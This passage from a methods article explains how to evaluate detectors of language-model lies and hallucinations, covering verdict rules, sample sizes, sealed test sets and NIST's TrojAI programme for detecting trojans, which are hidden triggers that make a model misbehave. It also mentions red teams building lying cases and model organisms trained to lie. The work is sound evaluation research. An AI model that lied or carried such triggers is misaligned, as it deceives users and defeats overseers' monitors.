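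|---|---|---|---|
| 0.037 | 0.025 to 0.049 | Survived | Survived |
| 0.030 | 0.015 to 0.045 | Survived in part | Survived |
| 0.010 | −0.002 to 0.022 | Uninformative | Failed |
| 0.003 | −0.009 to 0.015 | Failed | Failed |
| 0.010 | −0.027 to 0.047 | Uninformative | Uninformative |

A team that chose its rule after seeing the second or third result could pick the verdict it preferred.

The worthwhile-gain rule is usually the better choice, because the same-size rule can give a less precise result a better verdict. If the team in the second row quadruples the number of scenarios and again finds a gain of 0.030, the interval narrows to about 0.022 to 0.038. The verdict then improves to "survived" under the worthwhile-gain rule but drops to "survived in part" under the same-size rule. The same-size rule also treats the published gain of 0.04 as exact. With 100 answers of each kind and a correlation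 of 0.8, the original result had an interval of about 0.003 to 0.077, so the worthwhile-gain rule would have rated it only "survived in part".

The sample size has to suit the rule. The 180 lies in the earlier table are enough to show that some gain exists, but an 80% chance of showing that a true gain of 0.04 exceeds 0.02 takes about 710. These are the approximate chances of each verdict under the worthwhile-gain rule, for independent answers and a correlation of 0.8:

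| True gain | Answers of each kind | Survived | In part | Failed | Uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 100 | 18% | 37% | 0% | 45% |
| 0.04 | 1,000 | 91% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| 0 | 100 | 0% | 2% | 17% | 80% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0% | 3% | 89% | 8% |

A replication the same size as the original study would often be inconclusive. If the new probe were no better than the old one, such a replication would give the correct result only about one time in six.

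The rule should also name the statistical method. Kotawala describes two language models whose scores differed by 0.46 percentage points on about 10,000 questions. The difference was significant by one standard test (p = 0.049) but not by another (p = 0.054).

Vague wording can also lead to inconsistent verdicts. Hussain and Kantarcioglu define three verdicts for AUROCs above 0.85. A result is "validated" if its interval stays above 0.80 and it beats a text-only control by more than 0.05. It is "partial" if the interval is high enough but the lead is too small, and an "artifact" if both measures point to shortcuts in the text. On the HaluEval dataset, two of their methods had intervals well above 0.80 and no lead over the text-only control. Both met the written definition of "partial", but the paper labeled one an "artifact". The scheme also has no verdict for a test that is too small.

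### Opening the test set

The team can now settle everything else on validation data from scenarios that don't appear in the test set. It tries the same 20 settings on each probe and keeps the best for each, so both get equal tuning. Then it preregisters the plan and stores the final code and weights where any change would be noticed.

The team also prepares controls that could expose a fault in the test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test, which compares two samples of the same model, where no real difference exists. The method it adapts also had positive controls, in which a difference is known to exist. For the invented detector, the null test could compare two copies of the old probe trained on different random samples of the same data. For the positive control, the team could add noise to the old probe's scores until its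 validation AUROC drops by 0.04, then check that the main test detects the drop. If the test shows a worthwhile gain in the null comparison or fails to detect the drop, the verdict is "uninformative", whatever the new probe scores.

The team opens the test set once and runs everything in a single batch, including both probes, the version with the accidental step if there is one, the controls and a text-only classifier. Suppose the old probe scores 0.78 and the new one 0.81, with an interval for the gain of 0.015 to 0.045. Suppose also that the controls give the expected results and the text-only classifier scores 0.70. Under the worthwhile-gain rule, the claimed gain partly survives. The claim that the new probe reaches 0.84 has less support, because 0.81 is clearly lower on a test this large.

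If the text-only classifier had also scored 0.81, the verdict on the gain over the old probe would stay the same, but the team would have to add that the new probe had shown no advantage over that classifier.

The report lists all 40 validation scores and every test-set result. It also includes results for particular kinds of lie, but only as suggestions for further study, because with ten kinds and 100 lies of each, the standard error of each gain is back to about 0.019. The plan in *Toward AI epidemiology* also treats such breakdowns as exploratory, since spreading 500 cases over 27 groups leaves only about 18 in each. If the team tests many comparisons for significance, software such as the library in *evalci* (2026) can correct for all of them.

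### Who holds the sealed data?

When a team writes its own test set, outsiders have to trust its promise not to look at the results early. They have better evidence if an independent party holds the test set. The most developed example comes from TrojAI, a US government programme on detecting trojans, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Some of its detectors analyse a model's weights, which makes them closely related to internal-signal detectors.

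In the tests described in *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020), each team packaged its detector as a self-contained program, and the standards agency NIST ran it on data the team never saw and posted the score publicly. Teams in the separate *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022) submitted predictions instead, which reveals more about the test items than NIST's approach does. The challenge kept the test labels secret and limited each team to five submissions in its test phase.

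NIST also kept a second sealed set to check whether teams had adapted to the first. According to NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020), several teams met the success criteria on the second set, so the agency concluded that the teams as a group had not overfitted to the first. That result rules out a collapse in performance, but comparing each detector's scores on the two sets would have been a more sensitive check. The agency then released both sets and began a new round. Releasing old data lets outsiders look for wrong labels and shortcuts.

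Two later practices are worth copying. When Round 3 opened, Kulp-McDowall announced for the programme that detectors still on file had run automatically on the new data. This re-tested older detectors on data their makers could not have tuned them on, and it allowed old and new methods to be compared on the same items. The leaderboard also added a table of all submissions alongside each team's best, so anyone could count the attempts.

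Keeping the data fresh took a lot of work. NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists 20 dated datasets from June 2020 to April 2024, roughly one every ten weeks. Each test item was a whole trained model, and some models were unusable. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* collection of leftovers includes models that missed the required accuracy or whose triggers didn't work reliably enough. Overfitting still needed study even though the data was sealed, and the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) has a section on it.

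A sealed set of instructed lies would take much less work, because one model can write thousands of answers in a day. Most of the work would be checking labels, which would take 100 hours for 2,000 answers at three minutes each. A test of lies that come from training would take more work, since the holder would have to train several model organisms and show that their answers contradict their beliefs.

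Cooney and colleagues describe a setup that could divide this work. A red team builds cases of lying, and a blue team tries to detect them at an acceptable false-alarm rate. The red team would be a natural choice to hold the labels, as long as it has no detector of its own in the comparison. A good score would still apply only to the lies the red team thought of. NIST similarly warns that its leaderboard scores indicate performance only on the specific dataset.

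### What published guidelines cover

Dubanowska and colleagues end their re-evaluation of hallucination detectors by recommending that researchers first define hallucination rigorously, then compare a detector with naive classifiers and simple linear probes, and tune it on one dataset and test it on another. These steps would have revealed ReDeEP's reliance on the mix of tasks. The recommendations don't cover sample size, margins of error or what result would count as failure, so two teams could follow them and still disagree about a gain of 0.03.

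Miller's recommendations cover most of the missing statistics, including paired differences, grouped questions and planning the sample size. They concern tests of language models in general, so they don't protect against wrong labels or shortcuts. A team could follow all of them and still end up measuring, very precisely, how well a probe recognises data-to-text prompts instead of how well it detects what it is meant to detect.

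Neither set includes a fixed verdict or an independent party to hold the test data. Adding these would help meet recent calls, cited by Barez and colleagues, for claims about model internals to be falsifiable and reproducible.

Dubanowska and colleagues also make two demands that go beyond the procedure for the invented probe. A detector that claims to track truth should handle logical operations such as negation, and it should try to identify which part of an answer is wrong. The second demand would be useful for long answers, where a probe can correctly flag an answer as wrong but do so because of a true sentence. RAGTruth already marks the hallucinated passages, so a tester could check this without collecting new labels. When they wrote the guidelines in 2025, Dubanowska and colleagues knew of no purely activation-based detector that anyone had tested this way.
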